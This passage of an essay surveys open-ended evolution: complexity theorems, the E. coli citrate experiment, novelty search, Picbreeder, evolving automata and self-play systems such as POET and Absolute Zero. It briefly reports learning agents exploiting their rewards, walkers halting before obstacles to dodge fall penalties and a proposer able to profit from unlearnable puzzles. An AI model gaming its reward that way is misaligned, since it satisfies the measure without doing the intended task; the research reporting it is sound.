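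If new ways of naming numbers count as new functions, Chaitin's game is a counterexample to the strong claim that endless novelty requires changing objectives. But no computer can run the game exactly, because scoring the programs requires knowing which of them will ever stop, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine this.

### Two networks and a moving target

In a generative adversarial network, the generator's target moves as the discriminator learns to spot its fakes. Suppose half the real pictures show cats and half show dogs, and the discriminator sees equal numbers of real and fake pictures. Its best estimate of the chance that a picture of a given animal is real is

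real share / (real share + fake share)

If the generator makes only cats, the estimate for a cat is 0.5 / (0.5 + 1), or one third, and the estimate for a dog is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0), or 1. The generator can therefore fool the discriminator more often by making dogs. After it switches, the discriminator learns to give dogs a lower estimate and cats a higher one, so the generator can fool it more often by switching back.

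The derivation about averages helps explain this. Against a discriminator that has stopped learning, the generator does best by producing the single most convincing picture repeatedly. In an improved method called unrolled training, the generator instead learns to fool the discriminator as it will be after several more rounds of learning. A generator that makes only cats would do badly because the future discriminator would have learned to reject them, so the best response is now a mixture of pictures.

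If the generator makes cats and dogs equally often, and every picture is convincing, the discriminator can only guess, so it gives every picture a one-half probability of being real. The generator then cannot gain by changing, and its pictures are as varied as the real ones but no more so. Even an objective that is part of the dynamics can therefore stop changing.

The example also weakens the conclusion that the objective has to change. A particular picture's success will vary, but the generator always gains by fooling the discriminator, and the discriminator always gains by not being fooled. Guttenberg and colleagues allow for changing pressures instead of changing objectives, so their conclusion does not require either payoff rule to change.

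"Rules of the game" can also mean either the fundamental laws or the rules that hold at a higher level. In a well-mixed chemical soup, the temperature and acidity of the whole soup determine which reactions can happen. Guttenberg and colleagues describe how membranes changed this by letting cells keep their own internal chemistry, and how groups of cells later became individuals in their own right. These are among the best examples of life changing its own rules, yet the laws of chemistry stayed the same. Adams, Jacopin and colleagues (2024), in *An Open-Ended Approach to Understanding Local, Emergent Conservation Laws in Biological Evolution*, give a simpler case. A defect in a crystal persists as if a law protected it, because removing it would mean rearranging the whole crystal, but there is no fundamental law about defects. Fixed rules at one level can therefore produce new rules at another.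 *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) likewise suggests that evolution may give rise to the capacity for open-endedness, as when organisms develop language.

A new objective would not make the *StarCraft* agent knit, because the game contains no wool.

### Purposes that saturate

Hegelich and colleagues try to prove that a system with a fixed purpose must stop improving. In their model, a purpose determines which signals are relevant to the system, and the system learns only from those. They assume that more relevant experience never lowers the best performance the system could achieve, and that performance has an upper limit. If both assumptions hold, the best achievable performance must level off, however much computing power the system has.

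The mathematics is correct, but it depends on the assumption that the objective has an upper limit. This assumption holds for predicting where a ball will stop, since the error cannot fall below zero, but not for Chaitin's game, where a higher score is always possible.

Performance can also level off while invention continues, as in the earlier example of the laboratory that halves its measurement error every ten years. If the error starts at 1 millimetre, the improvements can never total more than 1 millimetre, so performance levels off in the mathematical sense. Yet each halving may require a kind of instrument that nobody has built before. A score that approaches a ceiling is therefore not enough to show that new functions stop.

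Hegelich and colleagues also consider systems that move from one purpose to another. Suppose a robot can detect whether a thing is red, whether it is round and whether it is heavy. It can then distinguish 2³ = 8 kinds of thing. Each purpose treats some kinds as relevant and ignores the rest, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible purposes. A new purpose counts only if it makes relevant at least one kind that no earlier purpose did, so the robot runs out after at most eight purposes. With 20 such properties, the limit would be 2²⁰, or about a million.

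This result is evidence that changing goals is not enough for endless novelty. A system can keep changing its goals and still run out of novelty if it builds them all from the same distinctions. It needs new distinctions, such as those Pask's electrochemical device gained by growing its own sensors. López-Díaz and Gershenson likewise separate systems that adjust parameters within a fixed space from living systems, which acquire new sensors, ways to act and codes. They argue that open-ended agency requires a system to revise this repertoire without losing its organisational continuity.

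But the test for a new purpose is too strict for studying functions. A robot that already pays attention to blocks because it stacks them might later use them as a ramp to its charger. This gives the blocks a new function without making any new kind of thing relevant. The limit of eight applies to what the robot can notice, but the robot may find many more than eight uses for those things.

### New information from a fixed machine

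The central theorem in Hegelich and colleagues' paper concerns Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. A program that prints a million zeros can be very short, but one that prints the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly has to contain nearly all of them, making it about a million bits long.

Let Hₙ be the history of everything a system has become after n changes to its framework. Hegelich and colleagues assume that each change adds new information that nobody could compute from the earlier history. If it adds at least c bits each time, then

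K(Hₙ) ≥ K(H₀) + c × n

where K is Kolmogorov complexity. Now suppose that the system is a fixed machine with a fixed starting state and no input. Anybody with a description of the machine could run it again to reproduce the history, and would only need to know when to stop. Writing down n takes at most about 2 × log₂ n bits, so

K(Hₙ) ≤ K(machine) + 2 × log₂ n + a constant

The two lines are incompatible for large n. Suppose the machine takes a million bits to describe and each change adds one bit. After two million changes, the history should contain at least two million bits. But the description of the machine and the number of changes together take up only about 1,000,042 bits. Therefore, no fixed, closed machine can keep adding information of this kind.

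The proof is sound, so the dispute is over whether endless novelty requires such information. A robot might use what it already knows about string and fish to work out how to make a fishing net. The net would add little or no information in Kolmogorov's sense, because a program could derive it from the robot's earlier knowledge, but it would do something that nothing in the robot's world had done before. Hegelich and colleagues accept that a fixed program can generate endless complexity in a looser sense. For example, a short program that runs all possible programs in turn would eventually produce every history a computer could produce. They don't count this as open-ended intelligence, because the program never selects one history over the others.

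Such information is also not enough for a new function. In Hegelich and colleagues' own proposal, a reasoning system that gets stuck on a statement it can neither prove nor disprove extends its axioms by adding either the statement or its negation. If the system chooses by tossing a coin and the statements are independent of one another, each extension adds about one bit. This satisfies a weaker version of the assumption, which requires only that information keep arriving at a positive average rate. That is enough for the theorem. Yet the system might never use any of its new axioms. Hegelich and colleagues note that their sequence of systems can continue indefinitely without containing anything a reader would call progress.

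The theorem also applies to several machines joined together. Two agents that each have 1,000 possible states have a million joint states, so if they follow fixed rules and have no input, they must begin to repeat within a million steps. Hegelich and colleagues show that an external memory of unlimited size removes this limit, because the agents can keep writing to new parts of it. But if the memory starts out blank, a short description of the agents is still enough to reproduce everything they will ever write, so new information has to come from somewhere else.

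### Adaptation times that nobody can compute

Hernández-Orozco and colleagues found a similar limit ten years earlier. They observed that the complexity of a computable system's state at time t cannot exceed the combined complexity of its rule, starting state, environment and t by more than a constant. Because the first three are fixed, only the increase in t can add complexity, and it does so very slowly.

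In what Hernández-Orozco and colleagues call strong open-ended evolution, complexity must keep rising without large drops. This is more demanding than endless growth in Kolmogorov complexity, which even counting achieves. A program that counts upwards will always reach numbers that are harder to describe than any before, but it also passes through simple ones, such as 1,000,000, so the complexity of its current state repeatedly drops sharply.

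They also use measures that treat random strings as simple, so adding randomness would not help. One of these measures, called sophistication, divides the shortest description of an object into a structured part and a random part, and counts only the structured part. Suppose a program can list all the states in which a system is adapted to its environment. The program and the number i are then enough to describe state number i. Most values of i are essentially random, so nearly all the structure is in the program, which stays the same size. The sophistication of the states therefore keeps returning to a low level.

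A system with strong open-ended evolution must therefore adapt at times that no program can compute. No program could even correctly identify infinitely many of those times. This condition is necessary, but it doesn't show how to build such a system. Unpredictability is not sufficient, since nobody can predict in general whether a program will stop, and most programs produce nothing new. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues work out only one example, a version of Chaitin's number game.

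The same limits apply to environments that change over time, since Hernández-Orozco and colleagues treat a fixed environment as a special case of a changing one. If a computable rule moves the target, an observer can include that rule in the description of the system, and the only part of the description that keeps growing is still the count of elapsed time steps.

Hegelich and colleagues' theorem applies to changing objectives in the same way. Suppose a robot rewrites its reward formula every month by a fixed procedure. Its first formula, the procedure and its starting state together form a fixed machine, so if the robot receives nothing from outside, its history cannot keep gaining irreducible information. Adams and colleagues make the related point that a program that edits other programs stays the same. A third program could edit the editor, but the third would then be fixed. If these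 theorems rule out endless novelty under a fixed objective, they also rule it out for a closed program that revises its objective.

A system can escape the information limit without a new objective by taking in information from its surroundings. For example, a robot with a fixed formula for curiosity may keep finding things that nobody could have computed from its design, as long as it can leave its room. If it is sealed in the room, rewriting the formula every month won't let it keep finding them.

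## Experiments with evolving systems

A sealed machine must eventually run out of new information, but it might produce many new things first. Experiments give some idea of how many. In some, the conditions stay the same throughout, while in others the experimenter keeps changing the goal or the evolving things alter the pressures on one another.

### Twelve flasks of bacteria

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski began growing twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Each day researchers move 0.1 ml of every culture into 9.9 ml of fresh medium, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold over about 6.6 generations. Growth stops when the small amount of glucose runs out. The medium, temperature and routine stay the same. Every 500 generations the researchers freeze samples, which stay alive, so a population can later compete against its ancestors.

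Selection favours whichever of these bacteria leave the most descendants under the same daily routine, with no programmer scoring them. This is about as close as biology gets to a fixed objective, so the experiment is the hardest case for the claim that endless novelty requires changing objectives.

To measure fitness, the researchers mix two types of bacteria in one flask and divide one type's growth rate by the other's. If one type doubles six times while the other doubles five times, the first type's relative fitness is 6 / 5 = 1.2.

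Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, tested whether fitness was approaching a ceiling. They compared two curves that some of them had earlier fitted to the first 50,000 generations. In both curves, w is fitness relative to the ancestor and t is the number of generations.

With a ceiling: w = 1 + 0.7007 × t / (t + 4431)

Without a ceiling: w = (0.00515 × t + 1)^0.095

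The first curve has a ceiling of about 1.70, while the second keeps rising, though ever more slowly. The researchers ran more than 1,100 competitions with samples of nine populations from generations 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000, leaving out three on which the standard test does not work. The curve with a ceiling predicted a gain of 1.3% over those 20,000 generations, and the one without predicted 3.9%. The bacteria gained 5.1%, and all nine populations improved.

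Fitness may still have an upper limit that is too far off to detect. If fitness follows the second curve, the bacteria would need about 89 million generations to double the fitness they had at generation 60,000, which would take roughly 37,000 years at the experiment's pace.

Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, found the same long-term rise when they recalculated fitness per daily cycle instead of per generation, although the two measures ranked the populations differently at almost every time point. The figures are easy to misread, however, because a newer strain that outcompetes its ancestor in a shared flask does not necessarily grow faster than the ancestor when each has its own flask (*The stagnation paradox*).

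Rising fitness also does not show that the bacteria gained new functions, because they can become fitter by getting better at what their ancestors already did. According to *Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs*, this kind of experiment seems to select for cells that start growing sooner after a transfer and then grow faster.

### The population that came to eat citrate

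One population did gain a new function. The medium contains citrate, which helps the bacteria take up iron, but *E. coli* normally cannot use it as food when oxygen is present. *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype* reports 327 mg of citrate and 25 mg of glucose per litre. The citrate level is so high partly for historical reasons. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* recounts that the recipe dates from 1950, when extra citrate helped with a method of isolating certain mutants, and that later laboratories kept the high dose although they rarely needed it.

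For about 31,000 generations, none of the twelve populations ate the citrate in their flasks. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* (Turner, Blount and colleagues, 2023) describes how a mutation then rearranged some DNA in one population. The mutation switched on the gene for a transporter, a protein that carries citrate into the cell, in conditions where that gene had been silent. The first cells with this ability grew only weakly on citrate. By generation 33,000, their descendants used it much better, and the population became several times larger.

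The ability to use citrate depended on earlier adaptations. Bacteria growing on glucose release acetate, and some cells in this population had adapted to feed on it. That adaptation apparently altered their metabolism so that taking in citrate, previously harmful, became slightly beneficial. *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* identifies one of the mutations involved, which helps cells grow on acetate and also helped keep the first weak citrate users from dying out.

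Eating citrate counts as a new function on both main philosophical accounts of what a function is. It contributes to the cells' capacity to grow, and selection kept the transporter switched on for that reason. The ability was new to the bacteria in these flasks, though other species also have it.

This function then led to another. The transporter sends one molecule out for every one it brings in, so the citrate users released succinate, fumarate and malate. A second line of bacteria in the same flask still could not eat citrate, but by generation 34,000 it could grow on all three of these substances. Turner and colleagues traced much of this ability to the loss of five letters of DNA, which repaired a broken sensor gene. When they put the repaired gene into the original ancestor, it could grow on them too. The ability was new to the experiment, but the species had probably had it before,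 since the ancestor carried a damaged copy of the gene.

The repair helped only when citrate users were present. Turner and colleagues took two strains from the line that could not eat citrate, one from generation 33,000 and one from generation 34,000, and grew them in competition. The later strain's relative fitness was 1.14 with citrate users in the flask but 0.94 without them, because it had become worse at growing on glucose. The number of foods in the flask had grown from one to at least five, and the two lines lived side by side for more than 10,000 generations before the line that could not eat citrate died out.

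Such innovations are rare. After 75,000 generations and billions of mutations in each population, only one of the twelve had evolved the ability to eat citrate.

### Whether the conditions really stayed the same

The researchers put the same medium into the flasks every day, but the bacteria then changed it. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* explains that the experiment uses little glucose partly to keep the cells sparse and discourage them from living on one another's waste. This still happened in a second population, where two types of bacteria have coexisted for more than 14,000 generations, supported by acetate produced during growth on glucose. The bacteria also came to rely on parts of the medium in ways nobody intended. Leiby, Harcombe and Marx (2012), in *Multiple long-term, experimentally-evolved populations of Escherichia coli acquire dependence upon citrate*, found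 that three more populations needed citrate to grow best on glucose, although they could not eat the citrate.

How much this weakens the counterexample depends on the claim being tested. The citrate population is strong evidence that new functions can evolve without anyone or anything replacing the standard of success. Nobody changed the routine, and at every stage a type of cell succeeded by leaving more descendants in the flask. But Guttenberg and colleagues allow for changing pressures as well as changing objectives, and the pressures here did change. Acetate helped make eating citrate advantageous, and eating citrate made the three waste products available.

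The steady rise in fitness is a better example of evolution under fixed conditions. Lenski and colleagues argue that interactions between neighbours should favour mutations that outcompete those neighbours, and that there is no reason to expect such mutations to keep raising fitness relative to a distant ancestor. The long-term gains therefore probably reflect the parts of the environment that stayed constant. This long refinement of old functions is the result that best fits a fixed objective. The new functions arose in a population that was changing its own medium.

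That contrast comes from a single population and may be a coincidence. One test would be to grow the bacteria in medium that flows fast enough to carry away their waste. If they still evolved to eat citrate, the case for changing pressures would be weaker.

### Goals that the experimenter switches

Computer simulations make it easier to change a goal and nothing else. In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005), Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved logic circuits, which take in zeros and ones and give a zero or a one as output. One goal was

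(x differs from y) AND (z differs from w)

and another was the same with OR in place of AND. If x = 1, y = 0, z = 1 and w = 1, the first comparison is true and the second is false, so the correct output is 0 under the first goal and 1 under the second.

In some runs the goal stayed the same, and in others it switched every 20 generations between goals like these two, which share the same subproblems. Kashtan and Alon called these modularly varying goals. Under a fixed goal, the evolved circuits usually worked but had no clear parts. Under the switching goals, they evolved one part for comparing x with y, another for comparing z with w, and a third for combining the results. After a switch, a small change to the third part was enough, so the population adapted within a few generations. Goals that changed without sharing subproblems did not produce this structure.

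Kashtan, Elad Noor and Alon followed this up in *Varying environments can speed up evolution* (2007), counting how many generations a random population took to reach a given goal. Switching between related goals could make this much faster than keeping the goal fixed, and the advantage was larger for harder goals. Changing the goals at random helped less. Switching probably helps because it pushes the population off a mediocre solution where it would otherwise have stayed, and related goals probably help more because they push it towards parts it can reuse.

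This is good evidence for the weak claim that changing goals helps, but not for continuing invention. The comparing parts are new functions on the causal-role account, but the experimenters had written the need for them into the goals. Once a population can satisfy both goals, further switching only sends it back and forth between them. Somebody would have to think of a new goal to get another new function.

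### Rewarding whatever is different

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley removed the task from the scoring instead. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), they evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. The mazes were deceptive, which means that the direct route towards the exit led into dead ends. In one version of the experiment, evolution favoured robots that finished closer to the exit. In the other, called novelty search, it favoured robots that finished somewhere unusual:

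novelty = average distance from the robot's final position to the nearest final positions of other robots

The comparison covered both the current population and an archive of past robots. Suppose the formula uses three neighbours. A robot that stops in a crowded dead end, with others 1, 2 and 3 units away, scores 2. One that turns into an empty corridor, with its nearest neighbours 20, 25 and 30 units away, scores 25, even if the corridor leads away from the exit.

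On the harder maze, selecting robots by how close they got to the exit succeeded in 3 of 40 runs, while novelty search succeeded in 39. The first method kept favoring robots that went deeper into the dead ends. Novelty search soon stopped rewarding robots for ending there because too many others already had.

Novelty search depended on the walls to succeed. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, it found the exit in only 5 out of 100 runs. This was because a robot could now wander off into empty space and stop in endless new places, nearly all of them useless.

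Stéphane Doncieux, Alban Laflaquière and Alexandre Coninx argued in *Novelty Search: a Theoretical Perspective* (2019) that, in the long run, novelty search behaves like drawing evenly at random from the space of possible behaviours. This is hard to do because a programmer can mutate a network directly but cannot directly request one that ends up in a certain corner of a maze. Someone must also define the space of behaviours first. If a maze has 100 squares and behaviour is defined only by the square where a network finishes, novelty search will eventually reach every accessible square and then have nothing new to find.

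The title of the 2011 paper refers to abandoning the task as an objective, but novelty search's scoring rule never changes. A robot that scored 25 early in a run might score 2 later only because the archive has filled up, much as a ball stops being rewarding for a robot that seeks learning progress.

The function of the successful behaviour is also unclear. The robot reaches the exit, but selection kept its ancestors because they ended up in unusual places, not because any of them got closer to the exit.

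### Pictures that nobody aimed for

Picbreeder was a website on which visitors bred pictures. A small neural network drew each picture, and a visitor chose the ones they liked from a screen of variants. The site then mutated the networks behind the chosen pictures to make the next screen. Visitors could publish their results for others to continue breeding. Over time they produced recognisable skulls, butterflies, cars and faces, often by indirect routes. Stanley bred a car from somebody else's picture of an alien face, when its eyes happened to turn into something like wheels.

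In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* (2011), Brian Woolley and Stanley tried to evolve some of these pictures deliberately, using the same kind of network but selecting automatically for similarity to the finished image. They mostly failed to reproduce the more complex images, which visitors to the site had found without looking for them. A plausible reason is that the intermediate images leading to a skull do not look like a skull, so a search that rewards resemblance discards them.

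This result is evidence against using resemblance to a particular picture as a fixed objective. It is much weaker evidence against broader fixed objectives, such as a consistent taste for interesting shapes, and failing to find one known picture doesn't mean failing to find anything new. Picbreeder also had standards, which its visitors supplied and which changed as they looked. A person who had just noticed a pair of wheels in a face might start wanting a car. The site is therefore good evidence that changing goals can help, but human minds did part of the inventing.

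How a search reaches a picture may also affect which pictures it can reach next. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Lehman and Stanley trained other networks to reproduce pictures from the site by gradient descent, the standard method of reducing a network's errors in small steps. The trained networks produced nearly identical pictures but worked differently inside. Changing a single connection in the network that visitors had bred to produce a skull could open the mouth or close an eye, while a similar change in the trained network tended to distort several parts of the skull at once.

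The first kind of network is a much better starting point for further variation, because its mutations produce other faces instead of smudges. However, Kumar and colleagues examined only a few pictures, and the two kinds of network differed in more than their objective. The bred networks had also grown gradually, through mutation and human choice, so the comparison cannot show which difference produced the tidier structure.

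### Predators, prey and a limit on the arms race

In the remaining experiments nobody sets a target, and the pressure to change comes from inside the system. Guttenberg and Goldenfeld simulated organisms that try to eat one another on a square grid. Every organism receives some energy at each step and attacks a random neighbour, and it can reproduce when it has enough energy and an empty square beside it.

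Each organism's genome has 2,048 letters. The capitals A to D are for attack, the small letters a to d are for defence, and the other 44 letters do nothing. A victim dies if its attacker has an unbroken run of attack letters and the victim has no matching run of defence letters. An organism with "ABA" could therefore eat one with only "ab". A longer attack can always get past a given defence, and a longer defence can then stop that attack. Guttenberg and Goldenfeld measured complexity by the length of the longest such run.

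The model ran on grids from 64 to 512 squares wide, and on every grid complexity rose at first and then levelled off. Larger grids levelled off at higher complexity, but widening the grid from 256 to 512 squares added less than widening it from 128 to 256. Two separate limits explain this pattern.

Mutation is one limit on how long a run can grow. Only 4 of the 52 possible letters can extend a run, and only at one of its two ends, whereas a mutation anywhere inside the run will probably break it. A mutation is therefore about 6 × L times as likely to shorten a run of length L as to lengthen it, which is 60 times at 10 letters and 600 times at 100. The advantage of being one letter ahead of the neighbours stays the same as runs grow, so at some length the damage from mutation cancels it out. On a large enough grid, reducing the mutation rate tenfold raised this limit about fourfold, measured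 from the level that chance alone would produce.

The other limit comes from the size of the population. Guttenberg and Goldenfeld suggest that an organism's longest runs are often spares that no current enemy tests. Selection does not protect these runs, so a damaged copy can easily spread by chance in a small population. On small grids, doubling the width gives four times as many organisms, and the ceiling's height above the same baseline also increases about fourfold.

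Complexity grew faster when mutations could also copy whole stretches of the genome than with single-letter mutations only, because copying affects short and long runs almost equally. But these duplications did not remove either limit, and even in a perfect case no run could exceed the genome's 2,048 letters.

The model shows that pressure from rivals can keep complexity rising under a fixed rule about who eats whom, but it gives little evidence of new functions. A 30-letter attack does the same thing as a three-letter attack, but against a better-defended victim. Nothing in the model could become a nest or a disguise, because a letter can only attack, defend or do nothing. Guttenberg and Goldenfeld also point out that the model has no separate levels of simple and complex organisms, which they think would require something like a real food web.

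### Rules that depend on their own state

In the predator and prey model, the rules of the world stay the same while the organisms change. Adams, Zenil and colleagues (2016) let the rules vary in *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms*. They used cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step, each cell's new value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. A rule gives an output for each of the eight possible triplets, such as 101, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

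The researchers called one row the organism and another the environment. The environment always followed one fixed rule. The organism's rule could change at every step, by one of three methods:

- The organism compares itself with the environment. Wherever a triplet that it contains is at least as common in its own row as in the environment, it reverses the output for that triplet.
- The organism takes its rule directly from the environment's current pattern, regardless of its own state.
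- Each output reverses at random with a probability of one half.

Only the first method makes the rule depend on the organism's own state. In the researchers' example, if 101 appears more often in the organism's row than in its environment, the rule's output for 101 flips, which turns rule 30 into rule 62.

A row of w cells that follows a fixed rule on its own must repeat itself within 2^w steps, because it has only 2^w possible patterns. Adams and colleagues called a row's evolution unbounded if its patterns or rules went longer than that without repeating. They called it innovative if no single fixed rule could have produced the same sequence of patterns. They counted a row as open-ended if it met both conditions. They tested rows of three to seven cells, and the table gives the percentage of sampled runs that qualified.

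| Cells in the organism | Depends on its own state, environment the same size | Depends on its own state, environment 2.5 times as large | Taken from the environment | Random changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.02% | 28.14% | 42.47% | 7.42% |
| 5 | 3.41% | 8.64% | 10.43% | 2.76% |
| 7 | 1.06% | 5.34% | 0.70% | 0.0005% |

The researchers conclude that dependence on one's own state is the best mechanism because it is the only one that scales. The results give this limited support. In the smallest rows, copying the environment produced far more open-ended runs than state dependence did. But copying produced far fewer as the rows grew, and with eight cells neither copying nor random change produced any. A state-dependent row can also use a larger environment without changing its method, while the copying row needs an environment of exactly eight cells, one for each output.

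"Unbounded" has a modest meaning here. An organism made of four cells in a row qualifies if it goes more than 16 steps without repeating. If its environment has ten cells, there are 2⁴ × 2⁸ × 2¹⁰, or about 4.2 million, combinations of organism, rule and environment. Because the procedure for changing the organism's rule is fixed, the organism and environment together must start repeating within that many steps. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that only part of a larger system can be open-ended in their sense.

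The condition for innovation does not select for functions either. More than 99% of the rows with copied or random rules met it, because a row whose rules change almost always behaves differently from a row that follows one rule. No pattern in these rows performs a function for its row or persists because of its effects.

### Networks that move between cycles

*Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* builds on that work with a model closer to biology. A random Boolean network consists of nodes that are on or off, and each node responds to a few others by a randomly chosen rule. Biologists use these networks as simplified models of genes that switch one another on and off. If the rules stay the same and every node updates at once, the network ends up in an attractor, a state or cycle of states that it never leaves. Biologists often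 compare attractors to cell types, because a liver cell and a nerve cell have the same genes but different lasting patterns of gene activity.

The researchers made networks of 100 nodes, generated 1,000 of them at each level of connectivity, and ran each for a million steps. They then added ways for the networks to escape from their cycles. One was to switch occasionally between several complete sets of rules. Another made some outputs depend on whether any, or all, of a chosen group of nodes were on. To score the results they used

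Ω = (1 / T²) × Σ (time spent in a cycle × length of the cycle)

where T is the total number of steps. The score is meant to be high when a network keeps finding new cycles and staying in them for a while. For a network stuck in one cycle, it shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer, and the same is true of pure noise.

Networks with fixed rules scored close to zero, as expected. When the wiring was fairly even and all nodes updated together, occasional switching worked best in sparse networks, and the group conditions worked best in dense ones. When the wiring was less even and the nodes updated in random groups, switching had almost no benefit. Constant random changes to individual outputs did badly throughout, because they destroyed the cycles before the network could settle into them. Even this limited kind of novelty therefore depends heavily on how the rules change, not just on whether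 they change.

Over a finite run, a network that stays in one long cycle can score as high as one that keeps finding new cycles. Suppose a network spends 1,000 steps in ten different cycles of 50 states each, with 100 steps in each cycle. Its score is 10 × 100 × 50 / 1,000² = 0.05. A network that spends all 1,000 steps in a single cycle of 50 states also scores 1,000 × 50 / 1,000² = 0.05. A longer run would not solve the problem, because the score of any network with a fixed, finite set of states must eventually fall to zero, as the researchers show.

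A new attractor also does not necessarily perform a new function. Unlike a liver cell, a random network has no body around it, and no process keeps any of its cycles because they are useful. The researchers acknowledge that their score does not show whether the recurring states are adaptive, and they suggest combining it with a measure of fitness. Their comparison supports this suggestion, because models of real gene networks, whose patterns of activity do have functions, scored near the minimum.

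### The experiments side by side

The table groups the experiments by the source of change. A moving target or changing rule did not reliably produce new functions. The clearest new function that nobody had specified appeared in bacteria kept under an unchanging routine, though the bacteria themselves were altering their medium.

| Experiment | Source of change | What stayed fixed | Did it show a novel function? |
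|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli*: rising fitness | None from outside | Medium and daily routine | No, old functions improved |
| *E. coli*: citrate | The bacteria's own waste | Medium supplied and daily routine | Yes, growth on citrate and then on its by-products |
| Logic circuits | The experimenters' goals | The set of goals | Only functions that the goals required |
| Novelty search | A growing archive of past behaviour | The scoring formula and the maze | Doubtful, since selection did not reward reaching the exit |
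| Picbreeder | Visitors' choices | The kind of network | New pictures, with people supplying the standard |
| Predators and prey | Rival organisms | The rule about who eats whom | No, longer attacks and defences |
| Cellular automata | The organism's state and its environment | The procedure for changing rules | No, new sequences of patterns |
| Random Boolean networks | Switching or conditional rules | The nodes and the procedure for changing rules | No, new cycles without a use |

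## Experiments with learning agents that make their own tasks

The bacteria that ate citrate gave their neighbours new foods, but only as a by-product. Some machine-learning systems produce new challenges by design. They repeat a loop with five steps:

1. Propose a task.
2. Attempt it.
3. Judge whether it was worth attempting, often by how hard it was.
4. Store the task, the solution or both.
5. Propose another task with the help of the store.

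A robot that picks its own goals based on its learning progress already runs a small version of this loop. Many newer systems write their tasks in a programming language, which gives them far more possible tasks to choose from. But each of these systems still has some part that the loop never changes, such as the payoff, the judge, the task language or a benchmark.

### From Go to walking

A program that learns Go by playing copies of itself faces a stronger opponent whenever it improves. By 2017 such programs were superhuman at Go and chess, but the board, the rules and the reward for winning never change. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, argued that no amount of competition at a fixed task will produce a system that can write poetry. They concluded that environments must change as well, "including ultimately the reward function".

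POET changes the environment but keeps the same reward function. It trains simulated two-legged walkers on strips of ground with gaps, stumps, stairs and rough patches. A walker earns points for moving forward, loses a few for tilting or using force, and loses 100 if it falls. It solves a terrain by reaching the far end with at least 230 points.

POET starts with one flat strip and one untrained walker. Once a walker scores 200 on its terrain, POET can copy the terrain with random changes, such as wider gaps. It keeps a new terrain only if a walker scores between 50 and 300 there, which rules out terrains that are too hard or too easy. It gives priority to terrains unlike the earlier ones. In the main runs, POET kept up to 20 terrains active at once, each with its own walker in training.

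POET also keeps testing walkers on one another's terrains, and replaces a terrain's resident walker with a visitor that does better. In one case, a walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle along in a crouch. At iteration 400, POET copied the terrain, added small stumps, and put a copy of the walker there. The copy kept stumbling until it learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, this upright walker replaced the crouching one on the flat ground, where it eventually scored 349, compared with 309 for the crouching walker after the same amount of training. About half of all attempts to replace a resident succeeded.

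Wang and colleagues then tested whether walkers could learn the hard terrains directly. They trained new walkers from scratch, using the same learning method, on three terrains that POET had solved, with wide gaps, rugged ground and high stumps. The best of five attempts on each terrain scored 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. These walkers had learned to stop in front of the first serious obstacle, which avoided the penalty for falling. POET's walkers scored above 230 on all three.

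A gentler control raised the difficulty step by step from flat ground to the target, using as many training steps as POET had spent on that target's line of ancestors. It often solved the easiest class of target but failed on the two harder classes. POET without transfer solved nothing in the hardest class. The comparison favours POET in one respect, because the targets were terrains it had already solved. Wang and colleagues accept that POET cannot guarantee to solve a terrain chosen in advance. Every version used the same reward formula. Changing tasks and transfers got the walkers to stop avoiding moves that risked a fall, without any change of objective.

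POET's three main runs each lasted 25,200 iterations, or about ten days on 256 processor cores. The terrains would eventually limit what the walkers could learn, because every terrain is a combination of stump height, gap width, step height, number of steps and roughness, each with a maximum. A walker can learn to jump over a stump, a new function for its legs, but POET can never give it a ladder or a door. According to *Enhanced POET* (2020), the original system also had trouble balancing creativity with optimisation.

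### Models that set their own puzzles

A programming language can describe far more tasks than five kinds of obstacle can. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a single language model write Python puzzles and then solve them. Each puzzle involved a program, an input and the resulting output, and the model had to work out whichever of the three was missing. A Python interpreter first ran the program, rejected the puzzle if the program failed or gave different outputs on two runs, and later checked the model's answer. The store of puzzles began with one program that returned its input. After that, the model's prompt usually included some of its earlier puzzles and an instruction to write something different.

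The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. Leaving out penalties for badly formatted text, the proposer earns

r = 1 − s, if s is between 0 and 1

r = 0, if s is exactly 0 or 1

where s is the share of attempts in which the solver succeeds. With eight attempts, a puzzle that the solver gets right once pays 0.875, and one that it gets right four times pays 0.5. A puzzle becomes worthless once the solver has mastered it, so the proposer has to move on even though the formula never changes. The interpreter and the three types of puzzle never change either.

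This formula measures difficulty, not learning progress, so it can reward puzzles that teach the solver nothing. Suppose a program scrambles its input so thoroughly that the solver can only guess which of eight numbers will come out. All eight of its guesses will be wrong about 34% of the time, and the puzzle then earns no reward. Its average reward is still about 0.53, slightly more than the 0.50 for a puzzle that the solver gets right half the time. The interpreter accepts the puzzle because the program gives the same output on every run. A proposer that kept writing such puzzles would have the same problem as the robot that keeps watching leaves in the wind.

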